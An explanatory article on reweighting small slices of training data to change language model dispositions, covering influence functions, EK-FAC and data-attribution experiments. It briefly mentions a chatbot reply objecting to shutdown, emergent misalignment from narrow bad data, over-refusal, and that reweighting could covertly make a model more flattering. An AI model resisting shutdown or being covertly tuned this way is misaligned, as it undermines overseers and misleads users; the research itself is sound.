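# Reweighting small parts of the training data to change a language model's dispositions

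## What it means to reweight training data

A language model learns its behaviour from examples of text, and by default every example counts equally, or nearly so. Reweighting means changing how much some examples count without changing their text. A developer can use it to try to shift a model's dispositions, which are tendencies that hold across many prompts. These include how often the model refuses requests, whether it admits ignorance, and what sort of character it shows.

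Suppose a developer has 64,000 example conversations for training a chatbot that bluffs too much. The developer picks out 1,600 of them, or 2.5%, that seem to bear on admitting ignorance, and makes each one count double, changing nothing else. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran experiments with these numbers on four models. They chose the 1,600 by data attribution, estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. For this they used an influence function, a formula that estimates how a behaviour would change if one example's weight changed slightly.

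Reweighting is appealing because nobody has to write new text, and the other 62,400 examples, which teach skills from arithmetic to email etiquette, stay in place. Whether doubling the slice changes the model's behaviour has to be tested.

Other people also have reason to want to know when training data has been reweighted. Reading all 64,000 conversations would not reveal the change, because the text stays the same and the difference is in a column of numbers or a line of configuration. The same kind of edit could make a chatbot more flattering, and users could not tell whether the change was deliberate or an accident of training. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, point out that developers often select training examples to save computing time, and that this selection is itself a reweighting that can unintentionally shift refusals or flattery. They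 want developers to report it as part of alignment work. Little public information is available at present. In the lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes the subject, how companies shape a model's personality, as largely unexplored in the open literature as of mid-2026.

### Loss and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the training example. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. After each batch of examples, the training program uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to adjust each of the model's parameters, and makes a small adjustment to lower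 the loss.

For a chatbot example, the program usually computes the loss only on the response. In an example from Thinking Machines' *loss functions*, a documentation page for a fine-tuning service, the prompt "The capital of France is" gets a weight of 0 and the completion "Paris" gets a weight of 1, so only the completion contributes to the loss.

Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a family of models whose data and code are all public. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens of a more selected mix, weighted towards maths, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents follows. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts with the responses it should give, and preference tuning uses pairs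 of responses, one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own attempts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of this recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning.

So the amount of text in "2.5% of the data" depends heavily on the training stage. In Olmo 3's pretraining, it would be almost 150 billion tokens, more than the whole of midtraining. In supervised fine-tuning, it would be about 52,000 conversations. The stages also overlap in content, since roughly 6% of the Olmo 3 midtraining mix is instruction data of the kind that fine-tuning uses.

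### Where the weight enters

Ordinary training lowers the sum of the losses over all examples. With weights, the sum becomes

L(θ) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + w_Nℓ_N(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and wᵢ is that example's weight. Luo and colleagues give the selected examples a weight α and everything else a weight of 1. Any α above 1 is upweighting, and their default is 2. Setting α to 0 removes the examples. In code this is a single multiplication: the program in Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* multiplies each token's loss by its weight and then adds everything up. An example with a weight of 2 pulls on the parameters twice as hard, in the same direction as before.

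Only the relative weights of training examples matter much. According to a comment in the source code of T5X, a training library from Google, the usual optimisers (the algorithms that use gradients to update the model) are "pretty much scale invariant", so doubling the weight of every example would have almost no effect. Upweighting one part of the data therefore reduces the relative weight of the rest.

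In the running case, the 1,600 selected examples now count as 3,200 and the other 62,400 count as before, for a total of 65,600. The slice has gone from 2.5% to 3,200/65,600, or 4.9%, and the rest has slipped from 97.5% to 95.1%. In general, a slice that starts with share s ends with

αs / (1 − s + αs)

which grows more slowly than α does. Bringing the 2.5% slice up to a tenth of the weighted data takes a weight of about 4.3, and bringing it up to half takes a weight of 39.

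These shares count examples, but the loss is a sum over tokens, and T5X by default weights every token equally. Long responses therefore carry more weight than short ones. If the 1,600 responses are one-sentence admissions of ignorance, 30 tokens each, and the others average 300 tokens, the slice holds only about 0.26% of the response tokens before the doubling and 0.51% after it. Percentages in this literature are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they are percentages of.

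### Repeating an example instead

A developer can also double an example's weight by putting it into the dataset twice. This adds ℓ + ℓ = 2ℓ to the total loss, the same as doubling the example's loss directly. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent when every training step uses the whole dataset. Large models are instead trained on small batches, and the two methods then give different results. Luo and colleagues, for example, use 128 examples per step, so one pass through the data takes 500 steps.

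An example with a doubled loss appears in one batch and contributes twice its usual gradient. A duplicated example usually appears in two different batches and contributes its usual gradient to each, with the parameters having changed in between. The average gradient is the same under both methods, but it varies more from batch to batch when the developer multiplies the loss. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives formulas for this variation. With the numbers from the running case, and assuming that all examples have gradients of similar size, the mean squared gradient of a randomly drawn example is about 2% larger under multiplication than under repetition. With a weight of 20, it would be five times as large as under repetition. Either method should therefore work for doubling an example's weight, but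 heavy weights are a reason to prefer repetition.

Order also matters. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the step size shrinks steadily after a brief warm-up, so a second copy near the end moves the parameters less than one near the start. Extra copies also lengthen the run, here by 12 or 13 steps, unless the developer drops other examples to make room. If the total stays fixed, the slice's final share is its unique share times the number of repetitions, the rule in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), so the doubled slice makes up 5.0% instead of 4.9%. Luo and colleagues avoid these complications by multiplying the loss and keeping the data in the same order in every run.

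Repeating text many times can also make a model memorise it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes verbatim recall as rare for text with only a few copies and rising with the logarithm of the number of copies. The harm can extend beyond the repeated text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez (2022) describes a model that performed like one half its size because 0.1% of its data appeared 100 times, making up a tenth of the training stream. More moderate repetition has limits too. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a model whose gains from maths data levelled off early when it saw the data about ten times.

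Those warnings come mostly from pretraining. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), they do not apply to fine-tuning on long worked reasoning. Olmo 3's developers went through their fine-tuning data twice. A second pass over all the data does not change each part's share, so it is not reweighting.

Developers already routinely repeat documents in pretraining to give better text more weight. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate their method with a curve that discards the bottom 40% of web pages by quality and includes the top 5% seven times. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, sets an "upsampling weight" of 3 to 10 for web documents, depending on how many duplicates of each document the developers had found. Developers could use the same code to target a disposition and would only have to change how they choose the documents.

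### Removing, rewriting and adding

Three other operations are often grouped with reweighting. One of Luo and colleagues' training examples shows how they differ. The prompt is "Is Aquaria's Luxaeterna and Shambala similar music or not something you know?" Although the prompt allows the model to say it doesn't know the music, the stored response compares the two with complete confidence.

Upweighting this example would train the model more strongly to answer that way. Removal, also called filtering or deletion, gives the example a weight of zero, so the model doesn't train on it. Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the response, for instance with a sentence that begins "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question". The developer could also leave the example alone and add new documents in which an assistant admits what it does not know. *Alignment Pretraining* takes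 this last approach, using documents about AI systems and how they behave. Upsampling is a looser term for raising the share of one kind of document, either by repeating old ones or by adding new ones.

| Operation | What happens to the 1,600 examples | Their share of the weighted data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, α = 2 | Same text, double the loss | 4.9% |
| Removal, α = 0 | They drop out | 0% |
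| Rewriting | Same prompts, new responses | 2.5%, with different content |
| Adding 1,600 new documents | Nothing | 2.4%, and another 2.4% for the new documents |

The shares are measured by number of examples. Strictly speaking, only upweighting and removal are reweighting, because they change how strongly an example affects the model but not the direction of its effect. Removal reduces that strength to zero. A rewritten response can change the model in a different direction, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating rewriting as a stronger form of reweighting. A result for one operation is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both are applied to the same 1,600 examples.

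### Measuring a disposition

A single reply is weak evidence of a model's disposition, so researchers give the model many prompts. They classify each reply, usually with a second model as judge, and report the share of replies that show the disposition.

Researchers need at least two rates to measure refusals. Zeng and colleagues measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests that merely sound sensitive, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

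One measurable part of truthfulness is abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is paired with precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which falls if the model says "I don't know" to everything. The judge model agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the scores include some error from the judge.

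Persona traits are harder to measure. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can depend on the wording and layout of the form. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) illustrates this with lotteries. A model that always picks option B will appear to prefer risk if B is always the risky choice, and only swapping the positions reveals the error. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two courses of action, one of which expresses a trait such as empathy. They sample 20 free-form replies per scenario and count how many recommend that course. If 14 do, the rate for that scenario is 70%. Some researchers also use a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates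 responses with a trait from responses without it.

The number of prompts limits how small a change anyone can detect. A rate of 40% on 400 independent prompts has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a shift of 2 points could be due to chance. Retraining on altered data can also move a rate for reasons unrelated to which examples the developer chose. Careful experiments therefore include a random control, which applies the same operation to an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If doubling 1,600 random conversations raises abstention as much as doubling the selected ones, the choice of conversations made no difference.

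The developer also has to measure dispositions other than the one they meant to change. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used examples of insecure computer code. A test with only coding questions would miss the broad bad behaviour.

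## Predicting the effect of a change in weights

The most reliable way to measure the effect of doubling an example's weight is to double it and train again. Testing each of 64,000 conversations this way would take 64,000 training runs, and testing every possible group would be infeasible. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on a model the developer has already trained. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s for small problems, in one case with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to modern machine learning.

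### From a weight to a behaviour

Start with a trained model whose parameters θ* minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ))

This is the weighted sum from before with every weight set to 1. Dividing by N does not move the minimum. Now give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ)

Setting ε to 1/N doubles the example's weight, and setting it to −1/N removes the example. In general, a weight of α corresponds to ε = (α − 1)/N. The new minimum is θ(ε), and the task is to calculate how far it is from θ* without retraining.

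At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. At the new minimum, therefore,

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Write Δ for the shift from θ* to θ(ε). If the shift is small, the gradient of J at the new point is roughly its gradient at the old point plus HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. In other words, H describes the curvature of the loss. The gradient at the old point was zero, so only HΔ remains. The gradient of ℓᵢ also differs slightly between the two points, but ε multiplies that difference and makes it negligible. This leaves

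HΔ + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ points in the direction that increases the loss on example i, and the minus sign reverses it, so extra weight makes the model fit the example better. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far the parameters move. For the same gradient, the shift is large in directions where the average loss is flat and small where it curves steeply, because even a small move there would worsen the fit to other examples. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

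The last step goes from parameters to behaviour. Let f(θ) be a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. It has to change smoothly with the parameters, which rules out a simple count of refusals. Luo and colleagues use the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of abstaining answers, written for 300 questions outside the training data. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of f gives the influence of example i:

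I_f(i) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

The raised T means to multiply the two lists on either side of it entry by entry and add the products. The predicted change in f is ε times this number. For a group of examples that all get weight α, the prediction is (α − 1)/N times the sum of their influences.

With f defined this way, a positive influence predicts that upweighting the example will strengthen the behaviour and that removing it will weaken it. Not all published scores follow this convention. Koh and Liang define f as the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks a training example that makes the model worse on that test example.

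### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter p, its probability of refusing a borderline prompt. Its training data contains 1,000 borderline prompts, 100 paired with refusals and 900 with answers. The loss is −log p on each refusal and −log(1 − p) on each answer, so the average loss is lowest at p = 10%.

Now double the weight of 25 refusals. The data then count as 125 refusals out of 1,025, so retraining gives exactly 125/1,025, or 12.2%.

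We can predict this without retraining by using the slope of the loss on a refusal, which is −1/p = −10, and the curvature of the average loss, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 11.1. The behaviour score f is p, so its slope is 1. The influence of a refusal is therefore 10/11.1 = 0.9. Doubling the weight of one refusal means ε = 1/1,000, which should add 0.09 percentage points. Doubling the weights of 25 refusals should add 2.25 points, which gives a prediction of 12.25%.

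| Change | Exact refusal rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Double 25 refusals | 12.2% | 12.25% |
| Give 25 refusals a weight of 11 | 28% | 32.5% |
| Remove 25 refusals | 7.7% | 7.75% |
| Remove all 100 refusals | 0% | 1% |

Giving 25 refusals a weight of 11 is like adding 250 refusals. Each added refusal has less effect than the one before, because the total grows and the model already refuses more often. The prediction gives every added refusal the same effect as the first, so it is 4.5 points too high.

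Each answered prompt has an influence of −0.1, so one refusal has nine times the influence of one answer, in the opposite direction. Refusals are rare in this dataset, so the model assigns them a low probability and has a high loss on them. Koh and Liang derive that examples with high loss also have more influence in logistic regression.

### Why language models need EK-FAC

In the toy model, H is a single number. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it is a table with 49 billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the table by approximating H⁻¹ times a gradient in many small steps. This can take thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the process must be repeated for every new f.

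Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the calculation up to models with 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, short for Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, which approximates the curvature with tables small enough to invert. It involves several simplifications:

- **Outputs that change in straight lines.** The method replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. This version never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant, called damping, makes sure that no direction is completely flat.
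- **Separate layers.** The method ignores interactions between the parameters of different layers, so each layer gets its own smaller table.
- **Two factors per layer.** A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, and its table would still have about 4 million billion entries. EK-FAC builds an approximation from one table of how the inputs vary together and another of how the gradients at the outputs vary together. These two have 272 million entries in total. The shortcut assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent.
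- **Corrected curvature.** The two tables define a set of directions in the space of weights. EK-FAC keeps those directions but measures the curvature along each one again, using sampled gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it adds 64 million numbers.

Grosse and colleagues applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so their estimates leave out any influence that passes through attention weights.

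EK-FAC still needs a gradient from every candidate example. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus, usually about 10 million sequences. This is much easier for fine-tuning data, where computing gradients for 64,000 conversations takes roughly as much compute as one more pass of training.

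It is unclear how much the curvature improves predictions in practice. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC clearly more accurate than a plain product of gradients, which leaves H out, but they did not check their scores by retraining. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong advice, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained with 12 random seeds per experiment. EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity between gradients, which takes much less compute.

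### Why the share of data is a poor guide

In the toy model, the refusal rate always equals the weighted share of refusals. This rule does not hold for language models, because all examples adjust the same parameters. Training on one prompt therefore also changes the responses to other prompts whose gradients point in similar directions.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining text that most increased the probability of a reply in which a chatbot objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but little of its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a passage from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks the crew why they cannot stay. Another result described a man close to death in a desert. Text can evidently affect a behaviour without looking like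 an example of it.

Influence is also unevenly spread. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the behaviour. This measure is crude because it leaves out negative scores. Still, no single sequence had much influence. A score of 1 would mean that adding one copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the reply by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

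Paulo and colleagues' retraining runs show that changes in behaviour can be far from proportional to the amount of data changed. After a model was trained on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) produced about the same rate, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. Many of the examples apparently taught the model much the same thing.

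Reweighting can also have almost no effect if the model already shows the behaviour. In the toy model, the influence of a refusal is 1 − p, which shrinks as refusals become more common. If 990 of the 1,000 stored responses were refusals, doubling the weight of 25 of them would raise the rate from 99% to only 99.02%. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. They therefore reject the rule that the most influential past examples should get the most weight in future.

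### Where the theory fails

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that this minimum is the only one, and that the weights change very little. The first two assumptions are usually false for neural networks, and the third holds only if the developer keeps the change small.

In Koh and Liang's tests, predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. The correlation was still 0.86 for a neural network that had not reached a minimum, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from its existing parameters.

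Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, got much worse results. They trained five larger image classifiers, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from the original starting point, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued from the trained parameters. These figures are noisy, with only 20 deletions per network, but none of them suggests a reliable prediction.

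The same scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, Bae and colleagues changed the weight of one example and trained the existing model further, with penalties for altering its other predictions or moving its parameters far. Influence functions thus predicted the effect of a minimal edit to a finished model, but a developer who reweights data usually wants to know what a new training run would produce. Luo and colleagues, for instance, retrain from the same base model each time, which resembles the comparison where influence functions did badly.

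Bae and colleagues divide the gap between prediction and retraining into five parts:

- **Non-convex loss.** The loss has many minima, and a run from the original starting point can end in a different one from a run that continues from the trained model.
- **Damping.** The constant added to the curvature has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the old parameters. Real retraining has no such penalty.
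- **Training stopped early.** If training ends before a minimum, the gradient of J is not zero, and further training changes the model even when the data stay the same. In a small language model with two layers, this was the largest part of the gap.
- **Straight-line prediction.** This is the error in the toy example.
- **Approximate inversion.** Any shortcut for computing H⁻¹ adds an error of its own.

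For single deletions, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. When Bae and colleagues removed more examples, the straight-line error and the gap due to different minima both rose sharply.

Doubling the weight of 25 of the toy model's 1,000 prompts matches the proportions of Luo and colleagues' default experiment. At that size, the straight-line prediction overstates the change by only 2.5%. Luo and colleagues found that upweighting often failed to move abstention as predicted. If their models behave anything like the toy model, the size of the weight change is probably not the main reason. This is only a rough guide, because a neural network's response to a weight change can be much less linear than a one-parameter model's.

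Adding up influences can also mispredict the effect of reweighting a group, because it treats each example as if the others stayed the same. If two nearly identical conversations teach a behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, since the other still teaches it, but removing both may eliminate the behaviour. Koh and Liang left the effects of groups as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) extended the formula to groups with second-order terms. Matlin and colleagues still warn that summed document scores do not equal a group's effect.

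Scoring whole documents was too coarse in one experiment, which used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a model with 160 million parameters toxic. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had combined the scores of toxic passages with those of ordinary function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Scoring tokens instead, and penalising the toxic clusters during training, worked much better.

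Finally, a method can predict f accurately and still be wrong about the behaviour. Luo and colleagues' f is the log-probability of particular abstaining answers, but they want to change how often the model abstains. A model might become ten times as likely to give those answers and still almost never give them.

### Newer estimators

Influence scores also depend on the checkpoint, the saved copy of the model used to compute them. Luo and colleagues point out that the example's gradient, the gradient of f and the curvature differ between checkpoints, so scores from two checkpoints are not directly comparable. An example's influence can also change during training, which affects when to add or repeat data.

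Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, proposed a method that works at any checkpoint and does not need the Hessian. It generates many slightly altered copies of the model by taking noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the parameters close to the checkpoint. For each copy, it records the loss on the training example and the behaviour score f. If f tends to be higher in the copies where the loss is lower, the example has positive influence:

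influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, f)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. To a first approximation this agrees with the damped version of the classical formula.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and comparing the results with the predictions. The method did about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling good copies. There is also no settled way yet to choose the sampling settings. The method's main advantage is speed on large models when there are few behaviours to study. On the largest language models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC.

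Another approach, trajectory-based attribution, follows the training run. Leaving an example out of one step slightly changes the parameters after that step. The method estimates how each later step shrinks or enlarges this difference, and what remains of it at the end of training. It does not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss. However, most versions assume stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also uses averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter.

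*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and tests both formulas on models trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 means the predicted order of the examples matches the actual order exactly.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
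|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, and so did lowering the learning rate, which makes each step smaller. In tests on small image classifiers, the error also grew with the number of steps left in the run. The ordering was almost perfect for examples near the end of training and worse for earlier ones.

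These correlations are for the smallest possible change, in which one example is missing from one step and the rest of the run stays the same. Doubling 1,600 examples changes most of the steps in a run, and Deng and colleagues did not test any change like that. Even for the smallest change, the better formula reached a correlation of only 0.28 on the Llama model at the higher learning rate.

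## Finding the examples to change

A developer who wants to double the weight of 2.5% of the data needs a ranking whose top examples, as a group, move the disposition more than random ones would, even if the predictions for individual examples are inaccurate. Paulo and colleagues showed that this is possible by sorting their bad career advice by estimated influence, cutting it into ten equal parts and training a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

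### From target responses to a ranking

The developer first collects target prompts with responses that show the disposition. For abstention, these could be unanswerable questions with answers that decline to guess. The responses can come from the model itself, but only if it already shows the behaviour often enough. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) wanted to trace toxic output to its training data, but their model's own completions were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other, so they used toxic completions from a public benchmark. About 10,000 target examples were enough, but 1,000 were too few.

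Target responses also share features unrelated to the disposition, such as being in English or giving advice. Subtracting a contrasting set removes much of their effect. Coalson and colleagues subtract the average gradient of non-toxic completions from that of toxic ones. Paulo and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 44 questions and have a judge model score them from 0 to 9. They subtract the question's average score from each answer's score and weight that answer's gradient by the result. The weights for each question add up to zero, so whatever all ten answers share cancels out.

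Next, the developer scores every training example and reads both ends of the ranking. Examples at the bottom may work against the disposition. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential 20% of the bad advice, the misalignment rate fell from 45% to about 40%, but removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Reading the examples also helps the developer decide what to do with them. For example, the response to the Luxaeterna question in Luo and colleagues' data is a bluff, so the developer might remove or rewrite that example.

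The developer should set aside test prompts before any scoring. Otherwise, the selected examples may suit those prompts and do little for the disposition in general. Matlin and colleagues recommend also testing on task formats that do not occur among the targets. Published experiments are often less strict. Paulo and colleagues took their targets from the same 44 questions they tested on. As a check, they built targets from only half of the questions and got similar results on the full set, but half of the test questions had still been used to build targets. Targets from one type of question, such as everyday advice, also worked reasonably well for other types, which is more reassuring.

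### Four kinds of score

| Kind of score | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A trained model, target responses and a gradient for every example | Whether training on the example makes the target responses more likely |
| Activations | A model, plus target responses or a trait direction | Whether the example resembles the disposition inside the model |
| Language model as grader | Written instructions and a model call for every example | Whether the text shows the disposition |
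| Safety classifier | A classifier for the relevant kind of harm | Whether the text is harmful |

**Gradients.** The simplest gradient score is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the target's, with no correction for curvature. Cosine similarity also divides by the gradients' lengths, so examples with large gradients do not dominate. LESS first rescales the training gradients as the Adam optimiser would. TRAK compresses gradients with a random projection, then estimates curvature in the smaller space. These scores and EK-FAC take a lot of compute. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using some shortcuts and scoring with a 160-million-parameter model, whose selections worked about as well for training the larger models.

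**Activation-based scores** need no gradients. One version compares the activations at the last token of a training example with those of a target response. Another uses a probe to measure how far the activations point in the trait's direction. A developer can run a probe on the base model, before any fine-tuning.

**Language model as grader.** The developer could ask a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how clearly a response admits ignorance. This works for any disposition the developer can describe. To save money, the developer can grade a sample and train a small classifier on the grades, an approach Matlin and colleagues mention for expensive judgments in general. However, a grader given only the text can't account for what the model being trained has already learned, so it might give a 10 to a conversation that would teach that model nothing new.

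**Safety classifiers.** Tools such as WildGuard, which flags harmful prompts and responses, take little compute and are ready to use, but they cover only the harms they were built for. Like a grader, they can recognise bad advice without predicting how it will affect a model. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on equal parts good and bad advice and tried to pick out the bad half. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, against 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with WildGuard did not change the misalignment rate any more than filtering with EK-FAC.

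The choice of score strongly affects which examples the developer changes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scores on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The scores used gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Scores of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but scores of different kinds agreed little. Agreement varied by task but was similar across models.

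### Attributing behaviour to a concept

Gradient scores usually start from particular responses, which contain a lot besides the disposition. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. The answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers used ordinary influence functions to find the training examples responsible for the answer, then grouped these by topic. The top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

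Their alternative keeps the influence formula and changes only the behaviour score f. Instead of the log-probability of a response, they use

f(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

where x is a prompt with its response, a is the list of activations at one layer, and v is a direction that stands for a trait such as "evil". The directions come from earlier work on persona vectors. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait inside the model, whatever words the response uses. For the revenge question, the top groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

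This is as slow as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two approximations. They leave out the curvature and ignore differences in how the parameters affect the activations for different inputs. What remains is roughly how far training on the example would push its own activations along v. That leads to Projection Difference:

v · (a(stored response) − a(model's own response))

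An example gets a high score if its stored response shows more of the trait than the response the model would have written itself. Vector Filter scores the stored response alone, which saves the time needed to generate the model's own responses. It can therefore give high scores to examples that only repeat what the model already does.

For 1,000 examples, an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the inverse Hessian. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. Only Vector Filter, the simplest probe, was more than 20 times faster than the ordinary influence function, while Concept Influence took about as long.

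Kowal and colleagues tested all four scores by removing examples and retraining. They used datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and school maths, each with half good and half bad responses. One bad response tells a diabetic that skipping every third insulin dose could help. A judge model rated the retrained models from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-scoring 10–20% of the data often made the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. But Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data, which had little in common with the test questions. Kowal and colleagues therefore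 recommend gradient-based methods when the training data differs a lot from the test questions, and probe-based methods when they are similar.

Some of the gradient methods' advantage over probes could come from overlap with the evaluation. The gradient methods apparently took their target responses from the answers the judge had rated, whereas the probes used only the trait direction. This overlap should not affect the comparison between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, because both used those responses.

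Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same MTBench score and an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging for a method that takes little compute, although all of these evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

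### Documents or tokens

Coalson and colleagues started from the detoxification experiment described earlier, in which removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Their improved method, IF-Guide, scores each token by its influence on toxic completions minus its influence on non-toxic ones. It starts with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens and selects those tokens, plus one neighbour on each side, until it has 2% of all tokens. It gives the selected tokens a weight of −1 in the loss, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

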